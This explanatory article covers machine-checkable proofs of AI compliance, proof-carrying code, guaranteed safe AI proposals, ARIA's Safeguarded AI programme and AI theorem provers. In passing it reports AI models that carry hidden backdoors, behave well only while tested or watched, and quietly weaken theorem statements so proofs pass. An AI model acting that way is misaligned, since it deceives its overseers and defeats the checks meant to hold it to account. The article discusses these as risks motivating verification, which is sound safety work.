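# Can AI Systems Prove Their Own Compliance?

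## What would it mean for an AI system to prove its own compliance?

A machine-checkable proof of compliance is a mathematical argument that a system obeys a stated rule, written in enough detail for a computer to check each step. Logicians and programmers have built tools for such proofs since the late 1960s and have used them on mathematical theorems, compilers and a few operating systems. The idea has since entered the debate about governing AI. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a manifesto by an MIT physicist and an AI researcher, proposes that powerful hardware should run only programs that carry a proof of their own compliance with agreed safety standards. People write these proofs far too slowly for that, so the proposal depends on AI systems finding them. It also depends on knowing exactly what is being proved, because "compliance" covers several different claims.

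### Specifications, proofs and tests

Every proof of compliance starts from a specification, which is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program or system must do or never do. To turn "The agent must not overspend" into a specification, someone could restate it as "For every list of requests, the approved amounts add up to at most 1,000" and define "request" and "approved". A formal proof is written in a logical language in which a program can check every step. Formal verification means proving that a program or system meets its specification on every input the specification covers.

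A proof covers every case, whereas a test shows only how the system behaves on the inputs tried. An article in The Indian Express (2026) on AI and mathematics illustrates the difference with the sum of two even numbers. Trying 2 + 4 and 10 + 16 shows that those two sums are even. To prove that all such sums are even, write the two numbers as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is even for any whole numbers a and b. Tests still have the advantage of running the real system in its real surroundings, while a proof applies to a mathematical description of the system, which someone has to get right.

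People write formal proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. The author types in the definitions and the theorem, then a series of tactics, which are commands like "split this into cases" or "replace this name by its definition". According to a tutorial from Lean, the tactics are only instructions for building the proof term, which is the proof written out in a very small core language. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, then checks the proof term. The core language treats a theorem as a type (as "whole number" is a type of data) and a proof as a program that yields a value of that type, so the kernel can check a proof by type checking. It works out the type of the proof it received and compares it with the theorem the author claimed.

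Automated verifiers, such as Dafny and Verus, divide the work between programmer and tool differently. The programmer writes ordinary-looking code and adds hints about what must hold before and after a function runs, what stays true on each pass through a loop, and why the loop ends. The tool turns the code and hints into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that settles certain kinds of formulas automatically, so the programmer doesn't have to write most of the proof. Slides from Lean's developers (2026) list two drawbacks: small edits to the code could break the solver's proofs, and Dafny users have to trust a lot of software. The developers are promoting a competing tool, but one of them, Leonardo de Moura, also created Z3, a widely used solver, so he knows the weaknesses first-hand.

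### Hard to find, cheap to check

Finding a proof is harder than checking one. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists. A computer can still search by brute force, going through all possible texts in order of length and checking whether each one is a proof. The search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever, and in general nobody watching an unfinished search can tell which will happen. Checking each text is easy because the computer only has to test whether the rules of the logic allow each step.

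Formal proofs have taken people many years of work. The mathematician Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, in hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales turned to formal proof, which took about 20 person-years and some 500,000 lines. Proofs about software also take years. According to the blog post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the formal proof of correctness for seL4, a small operating-system core, took roughly 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

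The same post describes how AI has started to speed up proof writing. Its author helps develop CertiRocq, a compiler with machine-checked proofs that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. In February 2026 the author asked Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model from Anthropic, to prove one of the compiler's translation steps correct, using a proof of a similar step as a pattern. The model produced a 7,800-line proof in about 96 hours. The author had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. The model made mistakes and got stuck, and the author gave it hints in English but wrote no proof code. Most wrong attempts did no harm beyond the lost time, because the proof assistant rejected them and the model tried again.

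Machine-written proofs are interesting for compliance because nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. A proof from a careless author or a deceptive system goes through the same check as one from an honest mathematician. Designers of proof assistants call the rule behind this the de Bruijn criterion. The software that searches for proofs can be as complicated as it likes, but it must pass its result to a small checker, which is the only part users need to trust. According to the Rocq reference manual, people can therefore install elaborate tactics written by strangers without fearing bugs in them, since the kernel will check the results. Anyone who doubts the kernel can write their own. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to doing so, this is "not an afternoon project" but well within reach of an amateur, and several independent kernels for Lean already exist.

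A checked proof can be relied on only if the logic is sound, the kernel is correct and the hardware works properly. If the proof is about a program that people will run, the compiler must also have translated that program faithfully. These make up the trusted base. A person also needs to read the theorem itself, because a kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The CertiRocq developer warns that language models sometimes quietly weaken a statement to make it easier to prove.

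### Proof-carrying code

Most proposals for provable compliance descend from a thirty-year-old scheme for safely running other people's programs. In the 1990s, an application ran much faster if part of it could run inside the operating system, but a fault there could crash the whole machine. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) and then *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) proposed that code from an outside source should come with a proof of its own safety.

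The host moves first. It publishes a safety policy, which lays down what operations it allows, under what conditions, and what a program may take for granted when it starts. Necula and Lee give the example of an operating system that keeps a table with one entry for each user. An entry has two parts, a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both parts of its own entry, may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero, and may touch nothing else in the table. If r0 stands for the address of the entry, and the data word sits 8 bytes further on, the policy comes to this, slightly simplified:

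```
may_read(r0)  and  may_read(r0 + 8)  and
(if content(r0) ≠ 0 then may_write(r0 + 8))
```

The producer of the program computes a single formula, the verification condition, from the finished machine code, working backwards from the last instruction. Each instruction that reads or writes memory adds a requirement that the access be allowed, and each branch splits the formula into two cases. For example, a program might load the tag, jump to the end if the tag is zero, and otherwise write to the data word. Its condition is that it may read r0 and that, if the tag is not zero, it may write to r0 + 8. This follows directly from the policy. If the programmer had forgotten to check the tag, the condition would have required permission to write in every case, and no proof of that exists. The producer proves the condition, attaches the proof to the code and sends both.

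When the code arrives, the host itself computes the verification condition from it and checks that the enclosed proof proves that condition. This check uses no cryptography or trusted signature. If someone tampered with the code in transit, the condition will usually have changed, and the proof will fail. In the rare case where the proof still passes, the altered program is also safe.

The host runs the program only after the proof has been checked, and can then run it any number of times without further safety checks. Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out which network traffic an application wants to see. Each proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds to check and had to be checked only once. Necula reports that the filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in the interpreted language that operating systems commonly used for the purpose. To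 keep checking fast, he had to cut down the logical framework he started from, because one kind of comparison in it could take exponentially long in the worst case.

Producing the proofs was the weak point, as both papers acknowledge. The packet filters were tiny and had no loops, so a simple theorem prover could handle them. Necula thought this approach was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped instead for compilers that would generate a proof while translating. Tegmark and Omohundro hope machine learning will solve the problem. They divide the job into four parts (finding the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code, generating the proof) and want AI to take over all but the specification, which people should control with AI's help.

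Necula and Lee also mention that the producer can make a proof easier by inserting an extra check into the program where the proof would otherwise be difficult. This matters for AI because nobody can derive an agent's next move from first principles. Engineers can instead put such a check between the agent and the world and prove properties of the check.

### A spending limit, proved

Suppose an agent, meaning an AI program that acts through tools such as a payment service, may spend at most 1,000 a day. Its requests go through a gate that keeps a running total of the day's spending. If the total plus the new request is at most 1,000, the gate approves the request and updates the total. Otherwise it refuses the request and leaves the total unchanged. If requests of 600, 500 and 300 arrive in that order, the gate approves the 600, refuses the 500 because it would bring the total to 1,100,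 and approves the 300, for a total of 900.

That test covered only one day. With ten requests a day, each a whole number from 1 to 1,000, there are 10^30 possible days, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about thirty trillion years to try them all.

Induction covers them all in two steps. Before any request the total is 0, which is within the limit. Now assume that the total is within the limit at some point in the day, and let one more request arrive. If the gate approves it, the new total is at most 1,000, because the gate has just tested exactly that. If the gate refuses, the total has not moved. The total is within the limit either way, so it is so after one request, hence after two, and after any number. In Lean:

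```lean
def limit : Nat := 1000

def gate (total request : Nat) : Nat :=
  if total + request ≤ limit then total + request else total

def day (total : Nat) : List Nat → Nat
  | []        => total
  | r :: rest => day (gate total r) rest

#eval day 0 [600, 500, 300]   -- 900

theorem gate_safe (total r : Nat) (h : total ≤ limit) :
    gate total r ≤ limit := by
  unfold gate
  split <;> assumption

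theorem day_safe (rs : List Nat) :
    ∀ total : Nat, total ≤ limit → day total rs ≤ limit := by
  induction rs with
  | nil => intro total h; exact h
  | cons r rest ih =>
      intro total h
      exact ih (gate total r) (gate_safe total r h)
```

`Nat` is the type of whole numbers starting at 0. `gate` takes the running total and a request and returns the new total, and `day` feeds a list of requests through the gate one after another. The theorem `gate_safe` proves the single step. In its proof, `unfold` replaces the word "gate" with its definition, `split` makes two cases of the "if", and `assumption` finds the desired fact among the hypotheses in each case. `day_safe` is the induction, where `nil` is the empty list, `cons` is a list with one more request at the front, and `ih` is the induction hypothesis. It starts from any total within the limit rather than from 0, because the total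 may have changed after the first request. When `total` is 0, the theorem covers every possible day. It also covers every moment of the day, since the requests up to that moment are also a list.

A person or a program could have written the proofs, which are the lines after each `by`. Someone who wants to rely on the result can skip them, but has to read the definitions and the statement of `day_safe`.

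The proof can catch a mistake that testing misses. Suppose the gate compared only the request with the limit and ignored the running total. It would then approve both the 600 and the 500, but testers who tried only days of small purchases would see nothing wrong. The proof would fail at `gate_safe`, which requires showing that `total + r ≤ limit`. The only facts available are that `total` and `r` are each within the limit, and the goal can be false even when both facts hold.

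The theorem covers only what the specification describes. Whole numbers in Lean have no upper limit, while a processor typically adds 64-bit numbers, which wrap round to zero when they get too large. (Necula and Lee included this wrap-around in their description of the machine.) The theorem also doesn't cover payments that bypass the gate or who resets the total at midnight.

Working systems already use proofs of this kind. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine that monitors agents using rules, such as one that keeps secret data out of the agent's context (the text it works from). A language model writes the Lean proof that a policy upholds its safety conditions. The proof uses induction over the sequence of actions, so the result holds for sequences of any length. The theorem for the paper's benchmark policy covers seven such conditions. Where a condition fails, the method is to look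 for a sequence of permitted actions that ends in a bad state.

### Four claims that all get called compliance

A company that advertises a "provably compliant" AI system could mean that software the system wrote meets a specification, or that an action the system proposes obeys a rule. It could also mean that a stated model produced a given output, or was trained as its developer declared. Or it could mean that the neural network itself stays within bounds on all inputs. These claims are about different things, and different parties produce the proofs.

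For software, the proof is about the program text, which has an exact meaning. The AI system that wrote the program, a second system or a human can write the proof, and a proof assistant or automated verifier checks it before anyone uses the program. The check does not involve the network that wrote the program or proof. The spending gate and the CertiRocq proof are both examples.

Compliance of actions can be proved in two ways, which people tend to confuse. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine requiring even an inscrutable AI system to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. *LEANGUARD* (2026) instead writes rules in Lean for the tools an agent may call, and compiled versions of those rules check each proposed call against trusted records, such as a snapshot of the shop's database and a journal of earlier events. All proofs are checked when the policy is built, so the agent doesn't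 have to prove anything when it makes a call. If it asks for 300 after an earlier 600, the gate adds the two and compares the sum with the limit of 1,000. The theorem about the gate establishes that this check enforces the rule.

Claims about which model ran, or how it was trained, need a different kind of proof. A cryptographic proof of computation is a short certificate that a computer carried out a stated computation correctly, and an auditor can check it without repeating the computation. Software on the developer's machines generates the certificate automatically from the run, without having to search for a proof. A zero-knowledge version reveals nothing except that the statement is true, so the developer can keep the model's weights (the numbers set during training) secret.

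When most people hear that an AI is provably safe, they probably think of the claim about the network, for example that for every possible input, this model never requests more than remains in the budget. The proof would be about the weights themselves and would have to come from a specialised tool that analyses the network's arithmetic, or from people working with such a tool. Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect much from this for language models, whose insides they call "far too messy" for easy formal verification. They would rather have neural networks discover algorithms, rewrite those as conventional code and prove things about the code, which replaces the claim about the network with one about software.

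An AI system proves its own compliance in the literal sense only when it writes the proof for its software or its actions. Proving one claim does not prove another. The gate may be flawless while the network behind it requests 5,000 every minute, or spends its permitted 900 on something fraudulent. An approved payment of 300 obeys the limit, but that is no evidence about the e-mail the agent sends next through a channel that has no gate. A developer can hold a valid certificate that the declared model produced a request, and the request can still be forbidden, because the certificate is the same whether the model is good or bad. Similarly, a theorem about a network's behaviour on all inputs would be of little use to a regulator who could not establish that the company was running that network. Assurance about the behaviour of the network in use requires both proofs.

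Careful authors state the limits of their own proofs. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) deals with permissions that may have lapsed by the time an agent's action takes effect. Its Lean development contains 139 theorems. One proves by induction that the authorisation rule stays safe over sequences of events, and 20 are counterexamples that show where a check or an assumption fails. The paper also lists what Lean does not prove, including the correctness of the cryptographic code, recovery after a crash, and the agent's intent.

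## Why would a regulator want proofs as well as tests?

AI developers mostly support their safety claims with tests. Before releasing a model, they run it on standard tasks, have people deliberately attack it (red-teaming), and fix the problems they find. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that this is not enough for systems that could do great damage. Its example is ChatGPT. Evaluators spent several months on the model, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

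Tests can provide estimates of how often a system fails, but these are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without one. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles. The estimate also assumes that road conditions stay the same, but human drivers may get more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

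Tests are less reliable against attackers, who don't pick inputs at random. A model that fails on one prompt in a billion is unsafe if somebody can find that prompt. Someone may also have planted a backdoor that is extremely hard to detect without knowing the trigger, and a capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A proof about every input covers the attacker's prompt and the backdoor's trigger.

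### An argument in four premises

Tegmark and Omohundro build their case for proof-based regulation on this advantage. They don't number their premises, but the argument needs four:

1. A checked proof holds no matter who wrote it.
2. AI will make proofs cheap.
3. People can specify the properties that matter.
4. Hardware can refuse to run any program that lacks a proof.

If all four are true, a regulator does not have to trust the AI system, the company that built it or the person using it.

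The safest of these premises is that a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, as long as the checker is correct. The checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, is only about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that proofs would become easy to produce. They pointed out that machine learning had already succeeded at other huge searches, such as chess and Go. They also expected language models to break proofs into pieces, which shrinks the search. If a proof amounts to 40 yes-or-no choices, a blind search has 2^40 candidates, about a trillion. A prover that can guess a halfway goal and prove each half separately has 2^20 + 2^20, about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that AI able to verify code at the strength they needed did not exist yet. The CertiRocq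 proof of 2026 is the kind of result they were hoping for.

They concede that nobody knows how to write "don't drive humanity extinct" in a formal language, so they would start with rules that are easy to state, such as one that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. It is much less clear whether anyone could write a formal definition of "harm."

The premise that hardware can block code without a proof of compliance has the least support. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably compliant hardware, tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems. They mention an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip, and a rare instruction slowly charges it until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's official design would not cover that capacitor. The premise also requires political agreement, because a chip without these safeguards will run anything.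 They therefore call for global standards that bind every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware.

### How a request would meet the gates

Tegmark and Omohundro define a provably compliant system as any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. Compliant software takes the form of proof-carrying code. Examples of compliant hardware include a lock that opens only for the correct key and a graphics chip that runs only proof-carrying code. A provable contract is a rule built into secure hardware, which checks that the rule's conditions hold before a device acts. Tegmark and Omohundro took the idea from the "smart contracts" that release payments on a blockchain and extended it to drones, robots and laboratory machines. A provable meta-contract controls how people may create or change other contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure.

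The paper applies its proposal to a bioterrorism scenario from the Center for AI Safety, in which a group uses AI to design a deadly virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under the proposal, the data centre's chips would run the design program only if it carried a proof of compliance. The program would release a design only with a proof that the design is safe for people. The DNA synthesiser would also require a proof, so it would reject a design from an illegal program. The drones would also need a proof to take off. An honest vaccine laboratory would have to produce the same proofs.

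Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug licensing, where a company has to satisfy the regulator before it may sell a drug, but here the machines would enforce the requirement. The chips could also be designed to stop working unless the regulator keeps issuing them digital tokens, which would give it an off switch.

The scenario depends heavily on a definition of "safe for people", which nobody can yet give for an arbitrary molecule. In their later paper with Dalrymple, the two propose a more modest near-term goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

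### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues widened the idea into a family of approaches they call guaranteed safe AI. A system belongs to the family if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

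One of their simpler examples is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and contain none of a listed set of security flaws. The world model describes what inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The verifier must show that the translation meets the specification under those conditions. One of their most ambitious examples is an AI that plans climate interventions and verifies that they would stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. This would require a trustworthy climate model.

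Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro's original plan, this framework does not require anyone to replace the neural network with conventional code. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier approves its outputs before they take effect. The guarantee also need not be absolute. It may be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the paper grades verifiers by how much they establish:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
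|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Improvised tests, then a standard set that allows comparison between systems |
| 3–5 | Automated tests with random variation, then tools that hunt for failures, first from outside the system and then using its internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
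| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including a formal proof that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above where a failure would be serious. They also grade specifications and world models. Specifications run from none, through rules in ordinary language that an AI interprets (level 2) and hand-written formal rules for limited properties (level 3), to a complete account of everything people want (level 7). World models run from none, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models derived from the laws of physics. The top world-model grade goes to specifications that hold in every possible world and so need no world model. The spending gate comes close to that grade because its theorem holds for any list of requests, whatever the agent is doing, whereas a rule against fraudulent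 payments would need a model of fraud.

A proof can be no more reliable than the world model behind it. The paper shows that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in ten thousand and n is a thousand, that lower bound is about 90%, even if the proof has no errors. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also want monitors that watch for signs that the model is wrong. They want a backup system that can take over as well, because some systems, such as a self-driving car on the motorway, can't safely just switch off.

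A proof requires the developer to write down the specification and every assumption, so that outsiders can dispute them. This would appeal to a regulator as much as the proof itself. Two states that distrust each other could also check the same certificate, much as parties to nuclear treaties verify each other's activities. The paper also predicts that costs will fall, because specifications and verification tools would carry over to each new model, whereas thorough testing has to start again.

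### Who has to show what

A regulator that requires proof specifies both who must show compliance and what counts as evidence. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator, but it does not insist on proof. A developer without the evidence may not go ahead, even if the regulator has not found a fault. The approach comes from other dangerous industries. The designers of a nuclear reactor, for instance, must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years.

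They suggest, as illustrations, limiting the chance of a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons to 1 in 100,000 and the chance of an unexpected economic shock to 1 in 1,000, but they don't specify a time period. Formal proofs are one of several kinds of admissible evidence, including tests of behaviour, studies of a model's internals, and company practices such as information security, safety culture and emergency planning.

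One of the tests Wasil and colleagues propose checks whether developers can detect deception from a model's internals. The examiner prepares two models that give identical answers. One has learned to follow its developers' instructions, while the other follows them only when it believes someone is watching. The developers have to tell the two apart using only the models' internals. If they can't, their tools can't provide useful evidence against deception. Wasil and colleagues admit that no study of model internals had yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that formal guarantees for the most advanced systems were rare.

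Limits this low are difficult to support with tests alone. To show with 95% confidence that something goes wrong in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses, a developer needs about 300,000 uses without a failure, under conditions like those of real use. For a harm such as a pandemic, nobody can run trials at all. The developer therefore has to argue from some theory of how the system works, and a proof can remove any doubt about part of that argument.

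### What became of the British programme

The largest public test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author on the guaranteed safe AI paper. According to the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. That success would then help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were working on methods for such guarantees, and ARIA had set aside a further £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the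 machine learning.

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in late 2025. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would arrive without its help. The money went into open-source tools for formal modelling and proof.

The case for the gatekeeper plan also weakened. Ammann writes that a timely international consensus on it had become less likely. The plan also assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which events had disproved, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. A gatekeeper is of little use if people can get such AI without going through it. ARIA dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks and turned mainly to cybersecurity.

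By late 2026 ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's reason for funding this work is that defenders must secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one workable chain of flaws. In October 2026, for example, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

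ARIA's change of course affects some of the four premises more than others. ARIA now expects AI to be able to do more with proofs, but it has lost confidence that the world would agree to put powerful AI behind a gate. Neither change shows that proofs work at the scale a regulator would need.

### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro's title calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that a claim can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that satisfies them. A computer has a finite number of states. So if no proof exists that it obeys a safety rule, there must be some way to make it break the rule, and a powerful adversary may find it.

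If a finite machine always obeys a rule and the axioms describe the machine completely, then a proof exists, because a list of every state the machine can reach would be one. But that list may be far too long for any computer to write down. Induction gave the spending gate a short proof, but not every program is guaranteed to have one. An engineer may therefore have a safe machine and no practical way to prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without anyone having the proof, but they object that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can manufacture.

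The main alternative to proof is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, supported by tests, monitoring and whatever theory is available. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that tests can reveal problems but can never show that there are none. That is true, but regulators in other fields do not require certainty. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% today. Dalrymple and colleagues credit a better theoretical understanding of engineering. Since this improvement did not come from machine-checked proofs, it supports theory in general more than formal proof. However, bridges do not have to withstand an intelligent opponent who searches their design for weaknesses. The case for proof is strongest where such an opponent exists and the rule is easy to write down, as with computer break-ins.

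Tegmark and Omohundro took a softer position a year later in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, written with Dalrymple and others. It recommends a portfolio that includes inexpensive tests as well as ambitious proofs, and states that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. The other route it describes, extracting readable rules from a network and proving things about those rules, still ends in a proof. Proofs also need tests, because only observation can establish that a world model matches the world or that a chip resists tampering. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page that a red team will attack every system its teams have verified. The "only path" claim is therefore defensible if the goal is certainty about a stated property, but too strong if the goal is to keep risk below an acceptable limit.

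### What the proposals take for granted

To get proofs soon, a regulator would need AI systems that can quickly prove claims about software of realistic size as well as textbook mathematics. People would have to write specifications that capture what they care about, and recognize bad ones drafted by an AI. Rules about effects in the world would also require a world model good enough to rely on. Checking an agent's actions would have to be fast enough to be useful.

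The proof must also apply to the system that is running, and Ammann lists ensuring this among the open problems. It requires hardware that an owner cannot secretly alter and a way to identify the model. Where the rule concerns the network's own behaviour, the developer needs a way to prove things about billions of learned numbers or turn them into code.

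## How do AI systems find formal proofs, and how fast have they improved in mathematics?

AI systems have written more formal proofs in mathematics than in any other field. In July 2024, the best system needed up to three days to solve a single problem from a school competition. In August 2026, a team of AI agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. That November, a mathematician working with Claude released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. All of these systems rely on the fact that a proof is hard to find but easy to check.

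### Propose, check, repair

In the simplest method, a language model writes a whole proof and the proof assistant checks it. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.

Take a small theorem. The sums 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 suggest that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so induction should work. A model might begin with this:

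```lean
import Mathlib

def oddSum : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => oddSum n + (2 * n + 1)

theorem oddSum_eq (n : Nat) : oddSum n = n * n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih =>
      simp only [oddSum]
      omega
```

`oddSum n` adds up the first n odd numbers. The tactic `rfl` settles the case of zero, where both sides compute to 0. In the other case `simp only [oddSum]` replaces `oddSum (n + 1)` with its definition. This goal remains:

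```
oddSum n + (2 * n + 1) = (n + 1) * (n + 1)
```

The model leaves it to `omega`, a tactic that handles addition, comparison and multiplication by fixed numbers. Lean answers with an error, because `omega` could not prove the goal. It doesn't multiply out brackets, so it treats `n * n` and `(n + 1) * (n + 1)` as two unrelated unknowns. The theorem is true and the plan is sound, but the proof lacks one fact. The repaired ending supplies it:

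```lean
  | succ n ih =>
      simp only [oddSum]
      have square : (n + 1) * (n + 1) = n * n + 2 * n + 1 := by
        ring
      omega
```

The tactic `ring` does multiply out brackets. It proves `square`, and `omega` can then finish.

Real errors are often just as mundane. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the Fermat project, describes a file that failed on several lines with the message "Ambiguous term". Claude traced the errors to the name `Gamma`. Mathlib, Lean's user-maintained library of formal mathematics, uses that name for both a function and a family of matrix groups, and the file had opened both parts of the library. Claude decided to write out the full name.

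Repairing a failed proof works well when the plan is right and a detail is wrong. If the plan is bad, the error message shows where the proof failed but gives little hint of what to try instead.

### Search, and training on the checker's verdict

Another approach is to build the proof one tactic at a time. The program starts with the theorem as its only goal and uses a model to suggest several tactics. For the sum of odd numbers, these might be `omega` and `induction n`. Lean runs both. `omega` fails, so the program drops it. `induction n` leaves two new goals, and the program must prove both. It gets tactics for each goal in the same way, building a tree of partial proofs.

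The tree soon gets too big to explore fully, so the program also needs an estimate of how promising each unfinished goal is. It can then focus on the better branches.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to make both judgements through reinforcement learning, which means training on the outcomes of its own attempts. The developers used a language model to translate ordinary mathematics problems into millions of formal statements in Lean, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training made the successful tactics more likely in similar positions. The improved system then returned to problems it had failed and could now solve some of them. When it faced the hardest competition problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of each one and trained on them in the same way before returning to the original.

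Mathematics suits this kind of training because the reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute. The checker's verdict can train a model without a constant supply of new human-written solutions, according to slides from Groupe Calcul (2026), a French scientific-computing network. Essays have no such checker, so a model trained on the opinion of a human or AI reader may learn to write what that reader likes. A correct kernel rejects a false step however persuasive it sounds. Even a mistranslated problem is usable, since it is still a definite statement to practise on. Pure mathematics also doesn't require a world model, and mathematicians have had decades or centuries to get its best-known statements right. Software can be checked too, but only once somebody has written the specification.

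The verdict is a flawed reward because it is all or nothing. A proof with one gap in a thousand steps gets the same verdict as nonsense, and a system that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. The easier variants help, and so does splitting a theorem into parts that can be proved separately.

### Dividing one theorem among many agents

Mathematicians who formalise a long proof usually begin with a blueprint, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of the formal statements and their dependencies. Volunteers with a few free hours can then pick one statement and prove it, even if the statements it depends on are still unproved, because Lean lets them write `sorry` in place of a missing proof.

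AI systems now draw up such maps themselves. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combines a search over Lean tactics with a language model. The model sketches an argument in ordinary mathematical prose and turns the steps into formal lemmas. If the system can't prove a lemma, it can revise the sketch.

Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University, extends the idea to dozens of agents. It divides the work into cards, each holding one theorem statement and, eventually, its proof. An agent can prove a card by assuming that certain other cards are true, and the agents use the graph of these dependencies to decide what to attempt next. The graph must not contain a loop, because then the proofs of two theorems could each assume the other. When the last unproved card that a theorem depends on is proved, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

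This arrangement means that no agent has to keep track of the whole project. The platform compiles each proof against only the statements of its children, so an agent can test a small lemma without loading millions of lines. It also stores a plain-language description of every card, so agents can search for results already proved before starting a new proof.

Agents can build a great deal on a false lemma before anyone discovers that it can't be proved. In the Fermat project, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on it began, and according to Anthropic this caught several false ones early. But on the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing through a case that it should have computed. A second agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that used the lemma.

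### Contest problems

For years researchers measured provers on collections of competition problems. The best known are miniF2F, drawn mostly from school competitions, and the harder PutnamBench, drawn from the Putnam exam for North American undergraduates. When miniF2F appeared in 2021, the first systems tested on it solved less than a third of its problems. In April 2025 DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached 88.9% on miniF2F but solved only 49 of the 658 problems then in PutnamBench. By that summer ByteDance's Seed-Prover had solved more than half of PutnamBench. A company release in May 2026 claimed 668 out of 672, but the company is the only source for that figure. These benchmarks no longer separate the strong systems from each other.

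New exams are better evidence, because their answers can't have been in the training data. At the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems in Lean. DeepMind's separate geometry system solved a fourth, and together they scored at silver-medal level. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Nature published DeepMind's paper on the result in November 2025, according to the timeline of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. By then, Aristotle had produced formal solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

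AxiomProver, built by the start-up Axiom Math, then solved all twelve problems of the December 2025 Putnam exam in Lean. Such results require an enormous number of proof checks. The Lean service behind AxiomProver, which Axiom also offers to the public, has handled more than 500 million requests.

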